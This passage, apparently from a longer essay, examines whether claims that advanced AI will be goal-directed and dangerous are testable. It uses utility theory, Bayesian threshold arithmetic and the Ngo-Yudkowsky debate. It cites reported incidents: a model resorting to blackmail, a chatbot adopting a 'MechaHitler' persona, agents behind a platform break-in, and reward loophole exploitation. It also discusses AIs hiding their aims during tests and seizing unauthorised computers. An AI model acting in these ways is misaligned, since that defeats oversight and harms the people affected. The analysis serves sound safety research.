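Economists face the same difficulty with the claim that everyone maximises something. If a person's utility may depend on anything, no purchase could contradict the claim. It becomes testable when economists restrict what utility can depend on. For the usual test, they assume that utility depends only on how much of each good a person gets, and that more is better.

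Suppose a shopper buys fruit in two different weeks:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a banana | What she buys | What she pays | What the other week's basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Week 1** | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 1 banana | $9 | $6 |
| **Week 2** | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 4 bananas | $9 | $6 |

In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 basket and had $3 left, enough for another apple and another banana. She turned down that larger basket, so she must prefer 4 apples and 1 banana to 1 apple and 4 bananas. In week 2 she could have bought the week 1 basket and again had enough left for one more of each, so she must also prefer 1 apple and 4 bananas to 4 apples and 1 banana. No single utility function of the permitted kind fits both purchases.

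The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that contradictions of this sort are the only ones possible. According to Afriat's theorem, a finite list of purchases fits some utility function on which more is better if and only if no such circle appears, either between two purchases or along a longer chain. The theorem also turns the question into arithmetic. For each purchase t, we look for a number U_t, the utility of the basket, and a positive number λ_t, the utility of an extra dollar at the time. For every pair of purchases s and t, they have to satisfy

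U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t × (cost of basket s at t's prices − cost of basket t at t's prices)

For this shopper, the two conditions are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 3λ₂. Each basket would have to be worth less than the other, so no numbers satisfy both conditions.

If she had bought the same two baskets in the opposite order, she would have passed. Each time, the basket she bought would have cost $6 and the other $9. The conditions become U₂ ≤ U₁ + 3λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ + 3λ₂, which hold when both utilities are 0 and both λs are 1. So her choices fit a utility function if she mostly buys the cheaper fruit each time, but not if she mostly buys the more expensive one.

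Economists can also measure how badly someone fails. On a scale that Afriat devised, we shrink each budget in our calculations until the contradiction disappears. Here that happens when we count only $6 of each $9, so the shopper scores two-thirds, and a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. A scale like this gives some meaning to Bales's suggestion that AI might approximate a maximiser. (Afriat's theorem covers choices without risk, so a perfect score would not show that someone maximises expected utility in particular.)

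Shah's method would make the shopper's choices consistent by treating an apple in week 1 and an apple in week 2 as different goods. She could never have bought week 2 apples in week 1, so she would be choosing between different goods each week and her two choices could not conflict. Without the rule that more is better, consistency is even easier to achieve, because she might be indifferent between all baskets, and then any purchase would fit her preferences.

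Some redescriptions are legitimate. The shopper may want to impress her neighbours with expensive fruit. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where she started, with less money, but the airline hasn't money-pumped her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris. We can tell legitimate redescriptions from excuses by checking what else they predict. If the shopper wants to show off, we would expect her to buy cheaper fruit when nobody is watching, but "she wanted exactly those baskets in exactly those weeks" predicts nothing about her next trip to the shop.

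For AI too, the coherence argument needs an assumption restricting what agents will value. Bales regards this as a serious drawback, because people hoped the argument would yield predictions from almost no assumptions. He suggests that researchers could support such an assumption by studying current training methods, if future systems are likely to descend from them, or by arguing that successful agents tend to have fairly simple utility functions.

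### A pressure towards having goals

Grace accepts that coherence is logically consistent with any behaviour, but she thinks this matters less than people suppose, because a claim can rule nothing out and still make some outcomes more likely than others. For example, "this coin lands heads nine times in ten" is consistent with a run of ten tails, but anyone who saw such a run would have good reason to doubt the claim. Grace argues that coherence might likewise change which behaviours we should expect from an AI without excluding any.

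This requires some agents to be less coherent than others, but by Shah's recipe they are all perfectly coherent. Grace replies that the agent's actual preferences are what count, not those an observer could invent for it. She imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade that adds morning classes and raises the price to $7, then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership with morning classes he can't attend, when he could have had the ordinary one for $5.

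An observer could say that the program wanted exactly that series of deals. But suppose it contains separate preferences for gym membership, for better membership and for saving money, and weights them differently in different comparisons. Then it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards, and if it can notice this and change, it has a reason to. Its makers have a similar reason to change it. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are happy where they are, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second is likely to drive off, once the couple inside agree where to go.

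Grace guesses that an agent that resolves such conflicts will usually end up with a more consistent version of what it already wanted. If it values a red ball at somewhere between ten and fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one exact sequence of purchases. It will also waste less effort working against itself, just as a company with one plan gets more done than a company whose three chief executives take turns reversing one another's plans. She therefore thinks that more coherent agents, on average, pursue goals more forcefully.

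Richard Ngo objected to how Grace separates preferences from behaviour, because her footnote explains preferences in terms of a tendency to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others. If we have to infer preferences from behaviour, Shah's recipe applies again. The objection is strong when behaviour is our only evidence, but weaker if researchers can examine the mechanism that produces a program's choices, or test many copies of the program under different conditions, as we did with the fruit trader.

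Grace doesn't claim that the pressure is strong. AI Impacts lists four conditions that an agent must meet before it will reform itself: it must detect the conflict, face a real enough chance of loss to make it a priority, regard the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. An agent might see no reason to change if it concludes that losing three cents is good because every trade that led to the loss was good.

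Human beings have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. Grace mentions the Allais paradox, in which many people prefer $1 million for certain to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If u(0), u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million, the first choice requires 0.11 × u(1) to be greater than 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

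### When "maximiser" is the best description

Ronny Fernandez suggests a different way to give the word "maximiser" some content. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (online by December 2019), he agrees with Shah that we can model anything as maximising expected utility, but adds that doing so is often a bad idea. He considers a system goal-directed if modelling it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it.

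A computer program could predict what the twitching robot will do by printing "twitch" over and over. Another program could simulate the world, work out the consequences of every possible movement and pick the movement with the highest score under Shah's function. It would be much longer and would predict nothing that the first doesn't. Assuming a goal is more useful with a chess program. Working through its code by hand would take far too long, but you can often guess its next move by asking what you would do if you wanted to win.

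On this definition, the claim that advanced AI will be goal-directed is not vacuous, because it would be false if some simpler description predicted the behaviour of such systems better. Fernandez thinks that most systems more intelligent than us will be best modelled as maximisers or something close to them, but he leaves the argument for another occasion.

Shah replied that the definition covers too much. Many of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, and they needn't fear that the laptops will take over the world. This objection applies to Fernandez's definition in terms of what is best for a particular person. It has less force against his alternative, which asks for the shortest program that predicts the system, since the length of a program doesn't depend on how much Shah's relatives know about computers. (It does depend on the programming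 language, but only by a fixed amount for any two languages.)

Another commenter argued that to find out whether a proposed AI is best described as a maximiser, we would have to work out how it behaves and compare this with what various maximisers would do. By then we could probably answer the question we cared about, such as whether the AI would deceive us, without using the definition.

### The premise about outcomes

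In a 2026 comment on Shah's essay, Yudkowsky argued that the essay misses how the coherence argument works in practice. He started with the fruit trader, then turned to AI developers, who often use reinforcement learning. Most such training grades a system by what happens later. A policy that goes round in circles gets a worse grade, so training removes it. Yudkowsky thinks evolution did much the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. A utility function that places enormous value on going round the circle is mathematically possible, but training of this kind would not produce an agent that had it. As an example of the result, he cited a recent break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argued that the AI agents responsible could not have managed it if they had cared about arbitrary sequences of small choices.

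Suppose the training score is the value of what the trader holds at the end. Keeping the apple scores three cents more than going round once and $3 more than going round a hundred times, so training favours keeping it. This gives a definite prediction that agents trained on such scores will seldom pay to go in circles. But the prediction covers only circles that cost the agent something during training. If nobody offered it a cherry for an apple, training would not have corrected its preference between the two. Bales similarly suggests that present-day methods would produce systems that resemble maximisers mainly in situations like those they trained in.

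In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the full argument has two parts. The first is a reason to think that outcomes are what matter to the agent. The second is the claim that, if so, a highly capable agent will seek resources, resist shutdown and so on. Byrnes accepts that training can supply the first part and lists other arguments that might, but he complains that Yudkowsky's earlier writing took it for granted. The argument needs the first part because a very capable agent might have a strange desire, such as to avoid all planning and act at random, and satisfy it perfectly without ever seeking anything.

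Byrnes also considers the shortcut of defining "coherent" as "effective at bringing about future outcomes". Coherent agents would then be goal-directed, but he notes that the derivation would be partly trivial and circular. If coherence only means avoiding losses by your own standards, it is compatible with any behaviour. The shortcut does exclude some behaviour, but its definition already contains the conclusion that coherent agents are goal-directed.

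Others in the discussion thought Byrnes defined "coherence arguments" too narrowly, since the term had long covered a wide family of arguments that often included Yudkowsky's point about training. This disagreement is largely about labels. Shah accepts that there are plausible arguments for expecting AI to have goals, and denies only that they follow from the theorems. Byrnes goes further and strongly expects future powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. Still, he thinks the lack of a proof is important because it leaves room to look for ways to build a capable AI that also cares about other things. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* likewise observes that many arguments move from what would serve an agent's goals to what the agent will do by assuming that AI systems have goals and optimise them. The paper says this assumption "may not be obvious".

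Byrnes illustrates the missing premise with a pretend stock market in a school. The pupils don't care how much pretend money they finish with, but they love to make the prices show funny numbers. However clever they are, they will pass up easy profits all term. One critic replied that such pupils would soon run out of money, and that those who traded sensibly would then control the prices. That is true if at least some of the traders want money. The reply applies to AI only if something removes the systems that don't care about outcomes. That could be a training score, competition between companies or a developer's decision about which systems to keep.

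## Unfalsifiability: what evidence could count against the claim

A claim can rule out specific behaviour and avoid circular reasoning, and still be impossible to test. Barnett and colleagues make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which traces the danger of AI to alien preferences it would acquire in training. They think a theory of how AI systems learn should predict something about existing systems, and that a theory with predictions only about superintelligent ones is "functionally unfalsifiable." They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual unfriendly superintelligence as proof.

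In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident involving existing AI systems, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and say they look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and his co-authors reply that everything on the list is recognisably human. Hitler, for example, was a real person. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answers them line by line and offers a stranger example, in which GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, took on a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit.

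Nobody had said beforehand which behaviours would count as alien and which as human, so each side could classify the incidents in its own favour. A system trained on human writing will usually misbehave in ways that some human has, but its misbehaviour will usually also be odd in some respect.

Barnett and his co-authors also argue that the evidence counts against the theory. They say it "would most naturally predict" that AI would plot to kill everyone, but millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training didn't cover, and rarely if ever catch it doing so. If the theory predicts plots and nobody finds any, it has failed a test, so it must be testable. This criticism is consistent with the charge of unfalsifiability only if that charge is aimed at the theorists, who, according to the essay, respond to every surprise by saying that their theory had always allowed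 for it.

A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. A conclusion can follow from its premises without an experiment, as in the third step of Good's argument. But the premises here are about what training does to AI systems, which people can study in existing systems.

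### Ngo asks for a prediction

In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about the same thing in a long online conversation. Yudkowsky thinks that any very capable mind will roughly maximise expected utility. Ngo, an AI researcher, was less sure and asked which successful predictions had come from the theory.

This was a fair question by Yudkowsky's own standards. His essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* advises readers to ask of any belief "what experience must *not* happen to you?" It says a belief "floats" if it permits everything.

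Yudkowsky answered that the theory predicts familiar things, for example that people want some things more than others, think some possibilities likelier than others, and act accordingly. It also predicts that someone will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money. Ngo objected that everybody expected this already. He thought a deep theory should also explain things in unexpected areas, and that if a theory has such strong implications for things we can't yet check, we should be able to learn something new from it about things we can.

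Yudkowsky compared this to a common complaint about evolutionary psychology. The theory predicts that people enjoy sex, and critics dismiss this as common sense, although organisms might just as easily have evolved to enjoy rolling down hills. He also said that we have only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, and that people who refuse to draw conclusions from them will end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought that having only two examples made the lack of successful predictions more worrying. He said that people cleverer than either of them had badly overestimated how well a theory fitted data they had already seen, and he regarded advance predictions as almost the only reliable protection against this.

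Yudkowsky claimed less certainty for his forecasts about AI than for physics. He said he would tell someone who proposed a perpetual motion machine that it couldn't be built, but he qualifies his AI forecasts by saying that the future is hard to predict. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest without a map, who has to guess which way is north and shouldn't walk as confidently as someone with a map.

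Yudkowsky is right that old evidence can support a theory, but only over rivals that fit the evidence less well, and "people want some things more than others" fits nearly every theory of behaviour, including those on which advanced AI would be harmless. He did make one advance prediction about AI, which was that if people train a large neural network until it solves lots of novel problems, it will tend to put weights on outcomes and on possible courses of events, and use them to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. This prediction describes a tendency and roughly how capable a network must be to show it. Ngo repeated that he was asking for predictions that had already succeeded.

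### Thrifty bacteria

A commenter on the conversation offered a prediction of the kind Ngo wanted. Many bacteria can turn a nutrient A into another nutrient B, and B back into A, which helps when their surroundings are sometimes rich in one and sometimes in the other. A cell that did both at once would waste energy, like a trader who pays for a series of swaps and ends up with the fruit he started with. The commenter predicted that at any given time we can assign a value to each chemical in the cell so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

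Suppose that, to a cell, A is worth 5, B is worth 3 and a unit of energy is worth 1. Turning B and a unit of energy into A is worthwhile, because it makes 5 out of 4. Turning A and a unit of energy into B makes 3 out of 6, so the cell should suppress that reaction. No values would justify both reactions, because A would have to be worth more than B and B more than A. A cell that ran both at once would therefore be a counterexample. The commenter didn't know whether anyone had checked for one.

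There would be exceptions, because a cell may burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly to a change. The commenter further predicted that whenever biologists investigate apparent waste like this, they will find that it does something useful. If they found no use, that would be strong evidence against the theory, though a defender could resist this conclusion for years by saying that nobody had found the use yet.

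Even if the prediction succeeded, it would be weak evidence about machines, because it would only show that evolution makes efficient cells. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said that people should ask how we know AI will resemble the theory, not whether the theory has impressive uses elsewhere. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the theory was clear enough to apply to AI. He pointed out that fluid dynamics isn't a theory of the economy just because money flows. He wanted advance predictions because they help distinguish a theory from a suggestive metaphor.

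### Driverless cars and two strawberries

The conversation then turned to how governments would react to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as ours. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's low expectations would hold in a world that had gone through a century of change in ten years and become ten times richer. Yudkowsky thought no such world would come about, writing, "I expect AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized."

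In a follow-up comment that November, he called this "incautiously put" and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if" or "would very tentatively guess that". His reasoning had been partly political. He thought that whoever could build AGI could also build a self-driving car, but might not be able to get it approved and onto the roads before the world ended.

The original prediction failed. Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week in several American cities. The Phoenix service was already running when Yudkowsky wrote, so he presumably meant something more widespread, but he didn't say how widespread. The softer versions do better only because they claim less. A tentative guess loses a little credibility if it turns out wrong, but "would not be the least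 bit surprised" loses none. The remark was about timing and regulation, so its failure counts more against Yudkowsky's sense of how soon AGI would arrive than against his view of what it would do.

Soares, the moderator, sought a firmer prediction by suggesting that Yudkowsky's theory ruled out a long period in which AI was much more than a shallow pattern-matcher but not yet able to end the world. Yudkowsky hesitated because he didn't think he would be entitled to complain if such a period occurred. In November, Yudkowsky said that he had understated his confidence, and that he would be very pleasantly surprised if people spent five years with AI systems that could dramatically increase world output and were using them to do so.

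The clearest test Yudkowsky offered was to get an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to the level of cells, though not of molecules, and put them on a plate. He doesn't think anyone can do this without the world ending, because he expects the first systems capable of it to be dangerous. Ngo found this test useful. It would show that Yudkowsky was wrong if somebody made the strawberries and everyone was still alive afterwards, though nobody would be left to record a result that confirmed his prediction.

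### Untestable, testable too late, and untested

People call a claim unfalsifiable in several situations. Sometimes no possible observation would count against it, as when its defenders can answer every failed prediction by raising the threshold for "sufficiently intelligent". Sometimes an observation could refute it, but only once the predicted event is due and it is too late to prepare. And sometimes the claim is merely untested, though anybody could test it now. This may be true of the prediction about bacteria.

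The dispute over AI is mostly about tests that come too late. In an earlier online discussion, Barnett argued that anyone whose model justifies great confidence about how things will end should be able to predict something about what happens first. Another commenter gave the example of an astronomer who says that an asteroid will hit the Earth. She may not know its colour, but she can say where it will appear in the sky before then.

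Defenders answered that outcomes are sometimes easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. You can be sure that the chess program Stockfish 16 will beat you even though you can't predict its moves. Similarly, no one can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is one in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

Barnett accepted that such cases exist but doubted that AI is one of them. The chess comparison assumes that people and AI will compete for a prize only one side can have. It also treats all humans as one player and all AIs as the other, and does not specify whether "winning" means killing the loser or just ending up with more resources.

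Predictions about a superintelligence also have no track record yet. Physicists know half-lives because they have counted decays in samples containing enormous numbers of atoms, and people trust Stockfish because it has won so many games. In both cases we can predict the outcome without knowing the details because we have seen many similar outcomes.

One commenter offered a case with no such record. Leonardo da Vinci saw that birds can fly and guessed that people could too, long before anyone had a working design. But this reasoning supports only the claim that something is possible. Barnett agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he objected to people who put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world stops developing AI.

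### Ten levels

If someone making the claim says roughly where the threshold might be, evidence can count against the claim gradually. Suppose there are ten levels of intelligence. The claim is that X first appears at one of these levels, each equally likely, and is present at every level above it. The rival view is that X never appears. Before anyone builds a system, each view has a probability of 50%.

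Now suppose that systems reach the first three levels and none of them does X. If the claim is true, there was a 70% chance of this, because the threshold had a 30% chance of being at one of those three levels. If the rival view is true, it was certain. The probability of the claim is now

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41%.

After *k* levels without X, the probability is (10 − *k*) / (20 − *k*). After nine levels, it is 1/11, or about 9%.

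The result depends heavily on where the claimant puts the threshold. The table compares this claimant with one who thinks there is an even chance that the threshold lies above level 10, and one who is certain that it does:

| Levels passed without X | Threshold within the ten levels | Even chance that it lies above them | Certainly above them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 41% | 46% | 50% |
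| 5 | 33% | 43% | 50% |
| 9 | 9% | 35% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 33% | 50% |

The last claimant can honestly stay at 50%, because none of the tests could have had a different result. But the tests also give nobody a reason to become more confident in the claim.

After three levels without X, a claimant can reasonably say that the threshold is more likely to be at level 4 than it seemed before. If the claim is true, each of the seven remaining levels now has a one in seven chance of being the threshold, up from one in ten. But it would be a mistake to move the 30% from the first three levels to the higher ones without also becoming less confident in the claim.

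The same arithmetic limits how evidence can make anyone more confident. At the start, there is a 5% chance that X appears at level 1, which would prove the claim, and a 95% chance that it doesn't, which would lower the claim's probability to about 47.4%. The weighted average is the original 50% (0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 47.4%). So anyone who would count X appearing as evidence for the claim has to count X not appearing as evidence against it, if only slightly.

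One commenter used this principle to argue that the theories of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, must have been testable all along. Its researchers had become more confident over the years, so they must have seen something that favoured their view, and seeing the opposite should have made them less confident. Another replied that mathematicians often learn something overnight without observing anything new. That is a fair exception, since people can become more confident by thinking harder about evidence they already have. A third said that much of their own change of mind came from watching others offer bad reasons and flawed plans for making AI safe. This is evidence mostly about the people who build AI, not about what a sufficiently intelligent system would do.

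### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks it only makes sense to call a theory unfalsifiable in comparison with another theory. He takes the word to mean that the two theories predict the same things, at least for now, so if one is unfalsifiable, the other is too. He gives the example of a dog in a burning room. Someone who says the fire will grow and kill the dog has made a testable prediction against those who expect the fire to go out, but so far has made no testable prediction against someone who agrees the fire will grow but thinks the dog will somehow survive.

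He complains that this is roughly what happened with AI. People who feared AI said that AGI was coming and would kill everyone, while most others said that it wasn't coming. Once AGI looked more likely, the others agreed that it was coming, but called the claim that it would kill everyone unfalsifiable.

Another commenter defended the usual meaning of "falsifiable." Under that meaning, "Jesus will never return" is falsifiable because his return tomorrow would refute it, but "Jesus will return" is not, because no day that passes without his return would refute it. Kokotajlo answered that each such day is still a little evidence against a return.

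The ten levels show how both can be right. If the threshold has no upper limit, observation could refute "X never appears" but not "X appears at some level", so the two claims are unequal in that sense. But any evidence that raises the probability of one lowers the probability of the other by the same amount. If the threshold is certain to be above the levels we can test, the tests provide no evidence about either claim.

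Barnett had told Kokotajlo that he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo describes his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme. So Barnett's complaint is that some people who fear AI don't say what they expect to see along the way, not that the fear itself is untestable. Kokotajlo agrees that it is good to judge people by whether they make such predictions. He says that fortune-tellers and pundits avoid predictions that differ from what their listeners already expect. He rates MIRI above the average intellectual in this respect, but below some others who work on AI risk.

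Häggström criticised one-sided demands for proof in a 2017 blog post about two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi. The question was whether people could build superintelligence by 2100. According to Häggström, his colleagues treated this like Popper's white swans, assuming that nobody could do it until somebody did, and dismissed every argument to the contrary as showing a "mere logical possibility". He called people who argue this way vulgopopperians.

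He then imagined an opponent who argues the reverse. If superintelligence is out of reach, the opponent says, there must be a definite obstacle, such as a proof that only blind search could find a design for it, and until somebody shows that such an obstacle exists, we should assume superintelligence is achievable. Häggström considers both positions equally arbitrary and thinks the two hypotheses should share the burden of proof.

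Dubhashi compared the worry about AI to the fear that the particle collider at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Häggström replied that physicists had published strong arguments that the danger from the collider was small, and that nobody had done the same for AI. His reply shows that we shouldn't assume by default that AI won't cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't make a catastrophe any more likely.

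Yudkowsky made a similar complaint to Ngo, who had recommended an essay by Paul Christiano without asking what its theory had predicted in advance. Christiano expects AI to transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky said that much of the essay explains why its theories needn't fit even what we know about the pace of human evolution. If neither side has passed a test, both should be less confident. One commenter argued that an untestable claim becomes suspicious when someone makes it with great confidence. That applies equally to confident claims that nothing will go wrong.

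### Changing a claim after it fails

In *Thinking About Thinking* (1975), the philosopher Antony Flew described what is now called the "no true Scotsman" move, a way of saving a claim. In a common version, a man says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When he hears of a Scotsman who does, he says that no *true* Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. By "Scotsman" he now means someone from Scotland who takes his porridge without sugar, rather than anyone from Scotland.

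The reply "It wasn't intelligent enough" restates the original threshold claim, as if the man in Flew's "no true Scotsman" example had talked about true Scotsmen from the start without defining the term. A claimant makes Flew's move only if he first commits to a threshold and then changes it, for example by saying that every system above level 5 will do X, then raising the level to 7 when a system at level 6 doesn't.

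Some changes of this kind are legitimate. The philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that scientists constantly protect their central ideas by adjusting other assumptions. He called such changes progressive if they lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away the failure. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, proposed an unseen planet and calculated its position, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of it. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's odd orbit. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit without it. Proposing Vulcan was reasonable, because people could look for it. Saying that Vulcan was invisible would have been an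 ad hoc rescue, a change that saves a claim from a failed prediction without making a new, testable one.

A prediction also has to be new to count for much. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one commenter denied that MIRI deserved credit for foreseeing that AI systems would exploit loopholes in their training. A 1998 paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, had already reported a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away from it.

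Yudkowsky's views on self-improvement may be an example of rescuing a claim from contrary evidence. He had long argued that an AI could become enormously powerful by repeatedly improving itself, but AI then advanced a long way just by using much more computing power. Ngo took this as a warning about relying on elegant abstractions. Yudkowsky answered that he had only ever meant that self-improvement would take an AI much further once it was advanced enough, not that it was how AI would first reach a human level. He said his mistake was overlooking a more boring route. Ngo replied that the argument had relied on the unstated premise that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant, and Yudkowsky conceded the point. The narrower claim may be what he meant all along, and later events haven't refuted it. But narrowing the claim produced no new prediction about the systems people had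 at the time, so the fact that they didn't refute it is not evidence for it.

A similar dispute is about whether MIRI changed its mind on human values. Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI's writers used to think it very hard to specify human values, meaning to build something that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could do this fairly well. Barnett said that one part of the problem had therefore turned out easier than MIRI had suggested, and that its researchers should acknowledge this. He didn't claim that GPT-4 *cared* about good outcomes. Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had always been talking about getting human values into an AI's preferences, not its knowledge, since a superintelligence would obviously be able to predict what people want.

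Older writings give some support to each side. *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, a 2013 post by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, shows that the distinction between knowing and caring predates GPT-4. But Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) also stressed how hard it is to spell out a wish. In its main example, a machine asked to get your mother out of a burning building might do so by blowing the building up. A program that can recognize what is wrong with that outcome removes part of the difficulty. Some defenders still hold the older claim. S.K., for example, maintains that nobody knows of a utility function that an AI could pursue without disaster.

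We can apply Lakatos's test without settling what everybody meant in 2007, by asking whether "it will know but not care" leads to new predictions. It does if it implies, for instance, that models at some stated level will give good answers to moral questions and then act against those answers when they have something to gain. If it implies only that an AI will care about the wrong things once nobody can stop it, its defenders have moved to the position in the last column of the table, where the results of the tests make no difference.

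### Agents that would hide it

Flew is also known for a parable in which a believer explains away every failed test. Two explorers find a jungle clearing full of flowers, and one of them says that a gardener must look after it. They keep watch but see nobody. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, and still find nobody. The believer says that the gardener is invisible, has no scent and can't feel electric shocks. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all.

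The suspicion that an AI is hiding its aims can also look unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's claim to be friendly is little evidence of what goes on inside it, because its makers trained it until it said so. Barnett and his co-authors reply that we could raise the same suspicion about anybody. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, but we don't take the poisoning idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

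We dismiss the plot because poisoners are so rare, not because the cookies are evidence of innocence, since a poisoner would bring them too. If one colleague in a million is a poisoner, and poisoners bring cookies ten times as often as other people do, the cookies raise the chance of poison to only about one in 100,000. We know roughly how rare poisoners are from long experience with colleagues. We have no such experience with highly capable AI, and the two sides disagree precisely about how likely it is to have dangerous aims. The analogy shows that the mere possibility of deception shouldn't make us more suspicious than we were, but it doesn't settle how suspicious we should be at the start.

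S.K. gives two reasons why good behaviour in tests might tell us little. The first is that leading systems probably know when people are testing them. The second is that no known system could survive without human help or take over the world, so one with bad aims would have nothing to gain by trying. Both reasons are plausible, but someone who can switch between them at will can explain away good behaviour at any level of intelligence.

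The claimant can fix this by stating the level at which systems become able to hide X. We can add to the earlier claim, whose threshold is equally likely to be at any of ten levels, that systems from level 7 upwards can hide X perfectly while weaker ones can't hide it at all. If the first six levels pass without X, the probability of the claim falls to 4/14, or about 29%, and stays there, because from level 7 onwards we would see nothing whether the claim was true or not. If the claimant says only that a capable system would hide X, without saying how capable, hiding could start at level 1, and the probability then stays at 50% throughout.

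Unlike the gardener's invisibility, hiding takes skills that people can look for. A system has to recognise a test, remember what it is concealing and keep its story straight. Examiners could give a system a harmless secret, tell it to keep the secret from other examiners, and see whether it succeeds. This would show roughly where the ability begins, even if the system has no secrets of its own. (A system might also pretend to be bad at keeping secrets, but that would already take some of the skill the examiners are looking for.)

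Whether an AI's behaviour could count against the claim depends largely on how suddenly it becomes able to resist control. Barnett and his co-authors expect AI to pass through a long middle stage, in which it can resist in some circumstances but not in others. If so, systems that want to deceive people should at first do it badly, and people should catch some of them. If systems throughout that stage were competent but honest, that would count against the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize the gap between an AI that is too weak to resist and one that would win. One commenter on the essay imagined an AI that doesn't consider rebelling until it is certain that nobody is testing it and that it would succeed. Such an AI would make no clumsy attempts, so any evidence about its aims would have to come from something other than its behaviour, such as its internal workings.

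## Naming a level: what a claimant takes on

Suppose a claimant predicts that every AI system scoring above 190 on some capability index will acquire resources. Nobody can move that threshold without other people noticing, but the claim is still hard to test. If a system above 190 orders a box of printer paper, the claimant could count that as acquiring resources. If it does nothing, the claimant could say that it had no tools, or no goal that resources would serve.

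### Six commitments

To rule out such answers, a claimant has to settle six things before the test. Here is one way to do it for the vague claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire resources:

1. A scale that doesn't depend on X. The claimant uses time horizons, which rate an AI system by the length of the tasks it can manage, measured by how long they take a human expert. Each task comes with a fixed amount of computing power, so no system can raise its score by getting hold of more.
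2. A level on that scale. The claimant chooses 200 hours, or five working weeks.
3. A description of X that somebody could detect. The system does X if it runs a program on any computer outside the ten that its instructions allow. The computers' logs will show whether it did.
4. The conditions. The system's goal is one that more computing power would serve, such as finding the shortest delivery routes for a supermarket. It knows about ninety other computers and nothing prevents it from using them. Nobody has trained it specifically to stay within limits of this kind.
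5. An expected rate. The claimant expects X in at least 60% of runs.
6. A result that would make the claimant withdraw. If any system above the level does X in 45 or fewer of 100 independent runs, the claim is wrong. A system that really did X 60% of the time would score that low by chance only about once in 600 such tests.

Another claimant might expect X in 95% of runs, or set the level at 2,000 hours. They can change the figures until the test begins.

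The conditions need the most care. Omohundro predicted that his drives would appear "unless explicitly counteracted", and developers train nearly all their systems to follow instructions. If the claimant doesn't specify beforehand how much training counts as counteraction, they can attribute any system's staying on its ten computers to its training. The claimant also needs to state a rate, because over enough runs almost any system will do almost anything once. Someone who predicts only that X "can happen" could count one run in 100,000 as a success.

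### Two scales in use

The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions as the AI systems, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each system's successes and failures. If a task takes a person t hours, a curve of this kind gives the system's chance of success as

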